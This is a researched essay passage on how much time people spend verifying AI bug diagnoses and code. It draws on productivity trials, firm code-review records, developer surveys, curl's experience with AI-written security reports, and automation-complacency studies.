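Few experiments have timed people on bug fixing alone, and those are small. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with the prover, the group with AI solved fewer tasks. AI did much better in *Time Travel* (2025), which tested a tool that searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. Seven developers who didn't know the project each debugged one bug by hand and another with the tool. They reported that the tool reduced debugging time by an average of 45.6% on bugs caused by parallel work or by other software the project relies on.

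Differences in the kind of answer developers received may explain much of the contrast. The history tool points to a specific piece of code that a developer can read quickly, along with the AI's reasoning, and the developer can confirm a suggestion with one click. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study received hypotheses that they had to turn into code before testing. However, one-click confirmation makes it easy to accept a wrong suggestion, and the reported time savings would not show whether developers had done so.

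*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which eight doctoral students repaired security holes with a limit of 20 minutes each. They took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without it, but 50% of the repairs made with AI worked, compared with 56% of those made without it. If the averages include the failed attempts, both methods took about 28 minutes per working repair. The researchers ran the pilot mainly to test their materials, and with so few people even a large difference could be due to chance.

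### What an average hides

An AI tool can save a lot of time on average and still waste time whenever it is wrong. If it diagnoses 80% of bugs correctly and the programmer catches every error, the average saving with the cost model's example times is 9.5 of 21.8 minutes, or 44%. But the one bug in five that it misdiagnoses takes 47% longer than without AI.

AI would still save time on average as long as each wrong answer wasted less than 58 minutes, which is roughly what one developer in METR's first trial lost on a single problem. A few such cases can determine whether a small trial finds that AI saves time or wastes it. AI could therefore have saved time on many of the tasks in METR's trial, even though the trial found a 19% slowdown overall.

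In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used data from METR's second trial to look for differences in time savings between tasks and between developers. The overall saving was 6%. Developers saved 12% on tasks for which they had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer whom AI helped most saved 25%. These differences are uncertain, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly to make the gap between tasks larger and did not calculate margins of error. They suggest that developers have some idea in advance of where AI will help. But each figure averages over tasks on which the AI was right and tasks on which it was wrong.

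To measure how much time wrong diagnoses add, researchers would need to record the AI's first explanation for each bug and later judge whether it was right. Hard bugs take longer anyway, and AI is more likely to misdiagnose them, so comparing the times for right and wrong explanations would also require an estimate of how long each bug would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues collected such estimates from their developers before each task, and on tasks without AI the estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. A future trial could use the same method and also record the explanations.

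## What company records show about code review

METR's trials followed a few dozen developers at a time, while companies' systems record the work of far more. These records show when someone opened a pull request, how long it waited, how many comments it drew and when someone approved it. Economists have used them to study how code review changes after a firm adopts coding agents. The records cover new features and code cleanup as well as bug fixes, and they don't show which fixes were based on a wrong explanation.

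### Code review before AI

Code review has been the main quality check in software since Fagan formalised code inspection in 1976, as Monperrus recounts in *The End of Code Review* (2026). It finds fewer bugs than people expect. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Programmers and managers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only about one in seven of the 570 review comments classified concerned a defect, and most of those dealt with small slips in logic. Suggestions for improving code that already worked were about twice as common as comments about defects. The reviewers' biggest difficulty was understanding the change and the reason for it.

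Review also depends on changes being small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long and passed review in under four hours, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that reading 200 lines an hour or less was effective for catching defects. At 200 lines an hour, a 24-line change takes about seven minutes to review, while a 1,000-line change from a coding agent takes five hours, more than the average Google developer spent on review in a week.

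*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), another study at Microsoft, found that a larger share of reviewers' comments were useful when they had changed or reviewed the file before. The share fell as a change touched more files.

A near-miss bug fix can easily pass this kind of review. The database lock in the duplicate-orders example is only a few lines long, and its logic, naming and style could all be perfect. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask whether customers actually tap the button twice, and nothing in the changed lines prompts that question.

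### What changed when firms adopted coding agents

The largest study of company records is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms monitor their engineering teams. The data combine coding activity from GitHub, tasks from the issue tracker Jira, calendars, and records of which AI tools people use. The paper's August 4 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms up to March 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November 14 version, which covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026.

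Firms that adopt agents early may differ from other firms in many ways, so a direct comparison could mislead. Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time at firms that adopted at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar one in September. Between February and June, the average time to approve a pull request rises from 10 to 16 hours at the first firm and from 10 to 11 hours at the second. The design attributes one hour of the increase to causes that affected both firms, and the other five hours at the first firm are the estimated effect of the agents. The full analysis combines many such comparisons.

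The design assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar trends if neither had adopted. Chen and Stratton support this by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That seems reasonable for purchasing delays, but it's less convincing if a firm buys agents because its managers have just demanded more output, since that demand alone would bring in more pull requests and lengthen the queue.

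Adoption is also an imprecise measure of AI use. In an earlier analysis of its data, Jellyfish counted a firm as adopting AI when it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Some engineers will have used AI on their own accounts before that, and others won't have used it afterwards. Both groups make the estimated effect smaller than the effect on an engineer who goes from never using AI to using it every day.

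The estimates for coding agents changed considerably between the two versions:

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

Jira counts an issue as resolved once the work is in use, so resolved issues are the closest of these measures to finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work, but their central estimate in November was above 12%. The November data include five more months, with newer agents, but also a different set of firms. Estimates of how much finished work agents add can evidently go out of date within a few months.

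According to Woodruff, the time code review took from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. The August version also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision.

Jellyfish had described the opposite trend, with pull requests moving through firms' pipelines faster, in a post about a preliminary version of the study that covered 500 companies. Much of the earlier data came from a time when AI mostly suggested code as people typed. Programmers using such a tool still read the code before submitting it, but with a coding agent, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

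### Longer reviews or just more of them

Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Someone who used to review code for 3.2 hours a week, as at Google, would spend about 80 minutes more on it each week. In the August version, they found no significant effect on employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. Firms therefore seem to have moved existing engineers from writing code to reviewing it.

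These numbers are consistent only if "active review" includes a lot of time when nobody is reviewing. If reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled. Instead it rose by an estimated 43.4%, only slightly more than the number of pull requests and almost the same as the number of lines of code. So reviewers probably spent about as long on each line as before. Most of the extra "active review" time was probably spent waiting for the author to revise the code or the reviewer to return to it.

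The queue formula in the cost model also predicts longer waits. Reviewers who were already busy 80% of the time could not have kept up with 35.7% more pull requests, so firms had to put more labour into review or let the backlog grow.

Woodruff argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny. Two days later, writing about the new version, Woodruff withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm responds "by reading harder". The labour estimates support the withdrawal, but they suggest that reviewers read more code rather than reading it more carefully. The rise in comments is some evidence of greater care, but if Bacchelli and Bird's proportions still hold, most of those comments are not about defects, let alone about whether a fix addresses the right fault.

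An average can also hide careless approvals. Suppose active review used to take an hour for every pull request and now takes 95 minutes on average. Reviewers could be approving a fifth of the pull requests within a minute and spending about two hours on each of the others. A firm would need the whole distribution of review times, preferably for bug fixes alone, to know whether that was happening.

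### Why bug reports did not rise

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Woodruff interprets the slow reviews as a safeguard under heavy load. More pull requests arrive, and in Chen and Stratton's model they arrive in a worse state, but users get only a little more software and report no more bugs. On this view, the extra code that didn't reach users was bad code that reviewers caught.

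The November figures imply that firms needed about 19% more pull requests for each resolved issue. Some of this increase probably came from reviewers sending back more bad work. But engineers might also have been splitting the same work into more pieces, which is easy when an agent writes the description and opens the pull request. Some of the extra pull requests might also have been improvements that nobody had entered in Jira as issues. The records don't distinguish between these causes.

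A flat number of bug reports is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears. Someone has to notice a failure, report it and classify it as a bug before it counts, and intermittent failures can go unreported for months. Woodruff notes that the study has no data on outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-generated changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

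Wrong fixes can even increase measured output. When the shop's team adds the lock and closes the complaint about duplicate orders, Jira records a resolved issue. When customers complain again and someone finds the automatic repeat, Jira records a second. A team that found the right cause at once would have resolved only one issue, so it would look half as productive on that bug. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become larger or more complex, which would make a simple count understate output. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no evidence that the average had changed. That check wouldn't detect the same bug being reported again as a new issue.

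### Who can review a fix

People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. Firms can't quickly hire more such reviewers, because learning a large system takes time. As Woodruff puts it, the number of people who understand each part of the system determines how much the firm can review.

When a bug is misdiagnosed, even a reviewer who knows the code being changed may not know the part of the system that contains the fault. The lock changes the server's code, so somebody who knows the server will probably review it. That person can judge whether the lock works but may not know that the app repeats an order after ten seconds. When an explanation puts a fault in the wrong component, the pull request tends to go to experts on that component rather than to the people who could recognise the mistake.

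AI reviewers could relieve the shortage. In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Monperrus thinks firms should go much further, arguing that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, and that having people review everything agents write can neither give meaningful assurance nor keep up with the volume.

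The company records support the point about volume, but they support the point about assurance less, because bug reports stayed flat while much more code came in. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who may later have to diagnose it, but an AI review does this only if somebody reads it. An AI reviewer could help catch wrong explanations by looking at the app as well as the server, but one that resembles the agent that wrote the fix may accept the same wrong explanation.

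Firms have a strong financial reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the years to 2031, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. The second figure assumes that faster review would work as well as review does now. Woodruff warns that a firm could also cut approval times by approving more changes automatically, and that this would look the same as a real improvement on a management dashboard.

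### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public GitHub activity and Microsoft's usage data to follow more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them may use AI privately. As a check, the study applies the same method to coding tools without AI.

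The study covered autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and return a pull request. The table shows developers' estimated output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version that users can install.

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
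| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effects to human bottlenecks in the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests. Review probably explains part of the pattern, but the largest drop comes between lines and files, before a second person normally sees the code. The measures used in the later stages also count different things. Someone who sends 2.5 times as many pull requests to the same project is still working on one project, and a project that publishes a new version every month can include any number of fixes in each version.

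Demirer and colleagues summarized the pattern in a single number by fitting a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one of these can replace the other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, so more code is worthless without more review. At a very high elasticity, plenty of code can make up for a lack of review. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which means that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm producing the same amount as cheaply as possible would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

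The model also gives the effect of more code when human effort stays the same. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A, the output of the next grows by a factor

G = [θA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could achieve. After a second stage with the same values, doubling the code raises output by only 9%. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much code would more than triple the next stage's output.

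So if 0.25 is about right, a team that already has more fixes than it can review gains almost nothing from an agent that writes more of them, and much more from fixes that are easier to review. The model has a separate parameter for how much AI output a reviewer can handle in an hour. A clear explanation with a decisive test would raise it, and a nearly correct one that takes an afternoon to disprove would lower it.

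The elasticity estimate is less reliable than the arithmetic. Demirer and colleagues inferred it from the shrinking effects in the table, without observing anyone replace reviewers with AI, so the problems with comparing those stages apply to the estimate too. The formula also holds human effort fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved people into review. In the model, unreviewed AI output contributes nothing, but a real team can merge and release a wrong fix without reading it, and that fix counts as output until somebody finds the mistake.

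The elasticity may also change. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* leaves open whether the drop reflects a basic limit of software engineering or firms that haven't yet adapted to agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues could judge the quality of the released software only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their data provide little evidence of whether it was any good.

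### Pull requests written by agents

Studies of agent-written pull requests are more relevant to wrong fixes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the merge rate itself is mainly of historical interest.

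A merge rate also doesn't measure how often diagnoses are correct. METR (2026) took patches written by AI agents for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and compared the benchmark's automatic grading with maintainers' decisions on whether to merge them. Maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests, but they also approved only 68% of the reference patches, the human-written solutions that the projects had originally adopted.

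METR therefore divides an agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This makes the comparison with human work fairer but doesn't identify which rejections were justified. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the reference patches, so a rejected fix may well have addressed the right cause. METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and expects better prompting to help.

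Approval doesn't show whether a fix treated the right cause either. A maintainer may reject a correct fix because it is untidy or doesn't follow the project's conventions, and accept the lock because it is short, well tested and closes a real gap in the code. Both decisions could be sensible given the information in the pull request. To count the fixes that treated the wrong cause, someone would have to check whether each original failure stopped, and why.

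### How much of the load comes from wrong explanations

None of these records separates the review time caused by wrong explanations from the rest. In the November figures, pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labour by 43.4%. If each pull request had taken as long to review as before, the additional pull requests would account for more than four fifths of the increase in labour. That would leave less than a fifth for everything else, including longer changes, poorer code and wrong explanations.

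But wrong explanations also add to the volume of pull requests. Suppose half of a firm's pull requests are bug fixes, and a tenth of those treat the wrong cause and later need a second fix. The second fixes add 5% to the number of pull requests. In the records, this increase looks the same as one from new features. The remainder is not a reliable upper limit either, because reviewers may have saved time elsewhere, for example by letting AI tools handle routine comments.

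A company could get a better estimate by sampling closed bugs, looking for later fixes to the same failure, and having an engineer judge whether the first fix addressed the fault. This would find some of the false acceptances, and the company could add up the review time spent on both fixes. It would miss most of the wrong explanations that people caught early. If an engineer spends an hour disproving an AI's diagnosis in a chat window and then fixes the bug unaided, the company's records will contain one correct pull request and no trace of that hour.

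## What engineers and maintainers report

Company records don't include the time engineers lose to wrong diagnoses in chat, but the engineers usually remember it. Surveys and interviews can therefore show where people find checking burdensome and whom they blame, but they are much less reliable for measuring how many minutes it takes. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, and there is little reason to think people estimate checking time any better.

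### Answers that are almost right

The most often quoted figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*. Of the 31,476 people who answered a question about problems with AI tools, 66% selected "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". The next most common complaint, at 45%, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

The question asked which problems people had encountered, so someone who had seen one nearly correct answer counted the same as someone who saw five a day. The question also covered all kinds of code, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong explanations of bugs. The second option, that debugging AI code takes more time, didn't specify more time than what. But almost a quarter of respondents said they didn't use AI tools regularly, so the 66% probably understates how common the complaint was among regular users.

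Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. Some of them may visit because they were dissatisfied with an AI answer. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 16% said they were visiting more to check where an AI answer came from.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of respondents chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" to describe their trust in AI. 12% didn't trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that the share of people with some trust in AI rose from 31% to 87%, but much of that rise probably comes from the new answer options. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could say in 2026 that they trusted output they could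 easily verify.

How people use AI may be more informative than how much they say they trust it. Among those who develop with AI, 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This roughly fits the cost model, since wrong answers about live systems are harder to test and do more damage.

### Authors who have not read their own code

The best survey of reviewers is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then emailed a survey to a random sample of 28,130 people there who had recently commented on a pull request, and 2,590 (9%) gave usable answers. People who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Three of the four researchers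 work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problems.

Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared the problems they saw in pull requests then and now:

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
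| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Written descriptions have improved, but authors have become less able to answer questions about their code. An agent will write a good description whether or not the author understands the change. If a reviewer asked the developer who added the lock how they knew that customers were tapping twice, the developer might have no idea.

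One interviewee asked authors about odd choices in their code and got the reply, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another tried to coach an author's AI through review comments, which the author merely passed on. The AI never got it right, and the interviewee felt that all the responsibility had moved to reviewers.

Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a pull request based partly on what they knew about its author. One interviewee said every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as if an intern had written it. That makes both correct and incorrect fixes slower to check.

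Fifty-six percent of respondents said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Of the survey questions discussed here, this one is the most relevant to fixes for the wrong cause, although some of the extra effort goes into working out what the author intended. In one case, an AI-written change fixed the reported bug but would have broken how people view their mail, and the team noticed this only after merging the change.

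Interviewees were more negative than survey respondents. They complained that authors handled comments badly and that the same mistakes recurred in later pull requests, while survey respondents said both problems had become somewhat rarer. Most interviewees had the heaviest review loads, so their accounts describe the worst-affected reviewers rather than typical ones.

Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty, and using it was not linked to less difficulty on any of the four measures that Newman and colleagues tried. People with too much to review have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that it fails. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Most respondents also said AI had made their reviews better (78%)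 and faster (68%). Reviews could be faster but harder to keep up with if the growth in pull requests outweighed the time saved on each.

### Surveys by companies that sell tools

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if people think human review is overloaded, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen review become slower and 25% had seen it become faster. The company records also show slower reviews, so the sponsor's interest is not a reason to dismiss that finding, but the 45% is not a measurement of the industry.

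Most respondents (82%) said they still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understand the intent of such code without understanding every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests.

Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production. The rest would find it hard to say how many wrong fixes their reviewers approve.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* similarly describes a "verification bottleneck", based on answers from more than 1,100 developers. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a similar interest to CodeRabbit's.

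Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools can hardly have become that much less useful in a year. Changed expectations or a different mix of respondents probably explain much of the fall, which is another reason not to rely on people's estimates of hours. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The JetBrains survey had a similar result, so some of the burden seems to shift from developers to their leaders.

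### How people say they check

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, then watched and interviewed 14 developers as they built an application with their own AI tools. All but one of the 116 had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Like Stack Overflow's 66%, this 99% is a share of developers, not of AI answers, so it doesn't measure how often they accepted buggy code.

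Latif and colleagues' comparison between respondents is more useful. Those who said they read AI code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. This doesn't prove that reading prevented the errors, because careful readers may be better programmers or may work on code where bugs are easier to notice. How well people understood the resulting code depended on whether they had written it themselves or whether it followed their team's conventions, not on their seniority. Latif and colleagues also conclude that verification took up most of the time that code generation had saved, but they had no comparison group working without AI.

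Most people seem to check AI output by running the code, although running a fix can't show why an error message has gone away. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by scientists, each about one recent task they had used AI for. Debugging was among the five most common kinds of task. Running the code came up in 53% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. The true shares may be higher, since people don't write down everything they do.

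The scientists also rated their confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings were not reliably related to the checks they described, but rose with their confidence in the AI and in doing the task alone. If a team asks its engineers whether they can judge AI explanations, the answers may therefore mostly reflect how much the engineers trust the AI and themselves.

Averages can also hide opposite changes among individuals. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 88 engineers rated twice, six months apart, whether AI made them spend more or less time on each kind of work. For reviewing code, 40% moved towards more time and 23% towards less, and for testing the figures were 42% and 22%. Those who moved towards less time may have become less careful or been getting better code. The average rating for debugging was just below "about the same" both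 times, so these engineers didn't feel that AI had saved them much time there. The second round was in April 2025, before most of them could have used today's coding agents.

### Nightly test failures at Westermo

Survey respondents rarely describe a particular diagnosis. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), however, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues asked engineers about specific AI reports on real failures at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Westermo runs automated tests on its devices every night. When a test fails, somebody has to search the logs of several machines to find out whether the fault is in the product, the test software or the test equipment.

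The researchers built two AI systems for this job, both running on GPT-5.4. One used a single agent, and the other used a coordinating agent that divided the work among four specialised agents. Both systems could read logs and information about the tests, but not source code. Their reports gave a root cause, a confidence level, the most relevant log entries, the reasoning, suggested next steps, assumptions and limitations.

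The researchers used two real failures to develop the systems and another two to evaluate them. For each of the latter two, six practitioners rated one report from each system and then discussed the reports for about 80 minutes. Their jobs ranged from test framework development to project management, so some knew the test environment better than others.

Participants rated the single agent's report higher on every measure for the first failure and the other system's report higher on every measure for the second. The difference was largest for usefulness, at 1.5 points for one failure and two for the other. Each system produced only one report per failure, so the ratings are weak evidence of which design is better. The participants mostly couldn't tell the two apart.

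Separately, each system analysed each failure 30 times, producing 120 reports in total. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the group of agents took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. The single agent's conclusions were also more consistent. Jansson and colleagues warn that consistent conclusions can still be wrong, and they had no independently established causes to compare the reports with.

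Participants especially valued the log entries, which gave them somewhere to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. A wrong report could therefore still save time overall by shortening the log search, which is a negative detour in the cost model. The entries helped less when the report gave the wrong time for them, because they were then hard to find. Participants found the AI's confidence level difficult to interpret and its account of its reasoning unnatural.

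They also warned that a plausible wrong conclusion could keep influencing the investigation after someone had set the report aside. One participant worried that if the AI describes part of the system as normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". This anchoring may be harder to notice than belief in a wrong cause. An engineer who rejects the lock explanation may still not think to question a passing remark that the app's behaviour looks normal.

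Participants thought the reports had little value for simple or familiar failures and more value for unfamiliar failures or less experienced staff. People are also least able to recognise a wrong cause in those situations.

The study doesn't show whether the reports saved time, because nobody timed how long the practitioners took to check a report or to diagnose the same failures by hand. The 40 seconds is the time the AI took to write a report. It is part of q in the cost model and doesn't measure t<sub>c</sub> or t<sub>w</sub>.

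### When the sender does not pay for the check

An engineer who asks an AI about a failure in chat checks the answer themselves, so they have a reason to stop asking if the answers waste their time. In a company, the author of a pull request can pass some of the checking to a reviewer. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that leaders don't account for the time reviewing takes. But the author and the reviewer work for the same employer and will meet again. A stranger who sends a bug report to an open-source project can leave all the checking to the maintainers and never return.

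The best-known example is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project began paying rewards for reports of security holes in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a blog post about AI-written reports, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. A false report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of labour, and most of the team worked on curl only part-time.

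About two reports arrived each week. Stenberg judged around 20% of them to be AI slop, meaning worthless AI-written text, and only about 5% turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg therefore did not count most of the invalid reports as slop, although some of their senders may have used AI in less obvious ways.

When 5% of reports are genuine, the team has to reject 19 for each genuine one, which takes at least 28 hours at the low end of Stenberg's estimate. In earlier years, more than 15% were genuine, and the same calculation gives less than nine hours. These are a maintainer's rough estimates, not timed measurements, but he was describing the handling of particular reports, which is probably easier to estimate than a general effect on productivity.

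Senders had very different incentives. Curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 reports, or about $1,100 each. Someone who thought an AI-written report had a 1% chance of being right could expect about $11 for a few minutes of prompting. If 100 people each sent such a report, the project would spend about 150 hours rejecting 99 of them. The break-even formula describes one person who gains from right answers and loses time on wrong ones. Here the project lost most of the time, so the sender could come out ahead at almost any accuracy.

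The curl project first asked people to disclose whether they had used AI, and threatened to ban those who sent slop. Then, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying rewards at the end of January 2026, mainly to remove the incentive to send poor reports. Ending the rewards doesn't make a false report quicker to check, and it takes money away from people who find real vulnerabilities.

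Report quality improved after that. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg described much less slop and many more good reports, often from people using AI. But the total number of reports had also risen, and handling them still took a lot of time. The end of the rewards and better AI models could each explain the improvement, and one project's experience can't separate their effects. It does show that more accurate reports don't necessarily mean less work for maintainers, who must confirm and fix every real security hole but can close a false report once they have disproved it.

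Bug reports made with AI could be useful even before 2026. In the autumn of 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes.

Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python programming language, wrote in *New era of slop security reports for open source* (2024) that such reports take time to refute because they look legitimate at first. One report claimed that urllib3, a Python library, used an old and insecure protocol. The code mentioned the protocol only to switch it off. This kind of mistake is particularly annoying because anyone who searches for the cited line will find it.

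The effects go beyond security reports. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 294 open-source projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The paper also cites Hora and Robbes, who found rules about AI in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Most of those rules allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

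Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject pull requests just because an AI had written them. They wanted a limited change, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, an author who answers questions, and somebody responsible for the code after merging. In effect, they wanted the sender to do some of the checking first. Some of their answers were about hypothetical scenarios, so they may be less patient when 20 AI-written pull requests are waiting.

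That seems fair, but it could put off honest newcomers, who often have the least experience testing and explaining a change. It also works only if the evidence takes real effort to produce, and an agent can write a convincing rationale and a passing test in a minute or two. For the duplicate orders, the server log would be much better evidence, because the sender would have to investigate the actual failure to get it, and the maintainer could read it in seconds.

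## Whether people check less carefully as AI gets better

A curl maintainer who has rejected 19 reports in a row will expect the next one to be wrong too, but would have some reason to check it less carefully if they had confirmed all 19. If people check less thoroughly as AI becomes more accurate, they lose some of the benefit of that accuracy.

People can miss a wrong explanation because they hardly check it, because they look only at the code it mentions, or because they look everywhere and still find it convincing. The evidence that people check less comes mainly from studies using flight simulators and laboratory search tasks. Experiments on where people look and what convinces them have used programmers, but none gave the programmers a long series of answers from either a more accurate or a less accurate AI. Predictions about how checking will change as AI improves are therefore partly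 guesses based on work outside software.

### Attention and reliable machines

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, as when an engineer adds the database lock because an AI recommended it. It also leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, as when a reviewer overlooks the app's automatic repeat because an AI review didn't mention it.

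Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions don't prevent it. Eladawy and colleagues' experiment with wrong patches is consistent with the finding about experts, since it found no significant difference between novices and experienced developers.

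In the classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people without pilot training steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to notice. Some participants had a system that caught the same share of faults throughout, and they noticed 33% of the faults it missed. The others had a system whose share switched between high and low every ten minutes, and they noticed 82%. When people had only the gauges to watch, they noticed nearly all the faults.

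This experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that a more accurate system gets less attention. Bailey and Scerbo tested that more directly in 2007 and found that people monitored the automation less well when it was more reliable.

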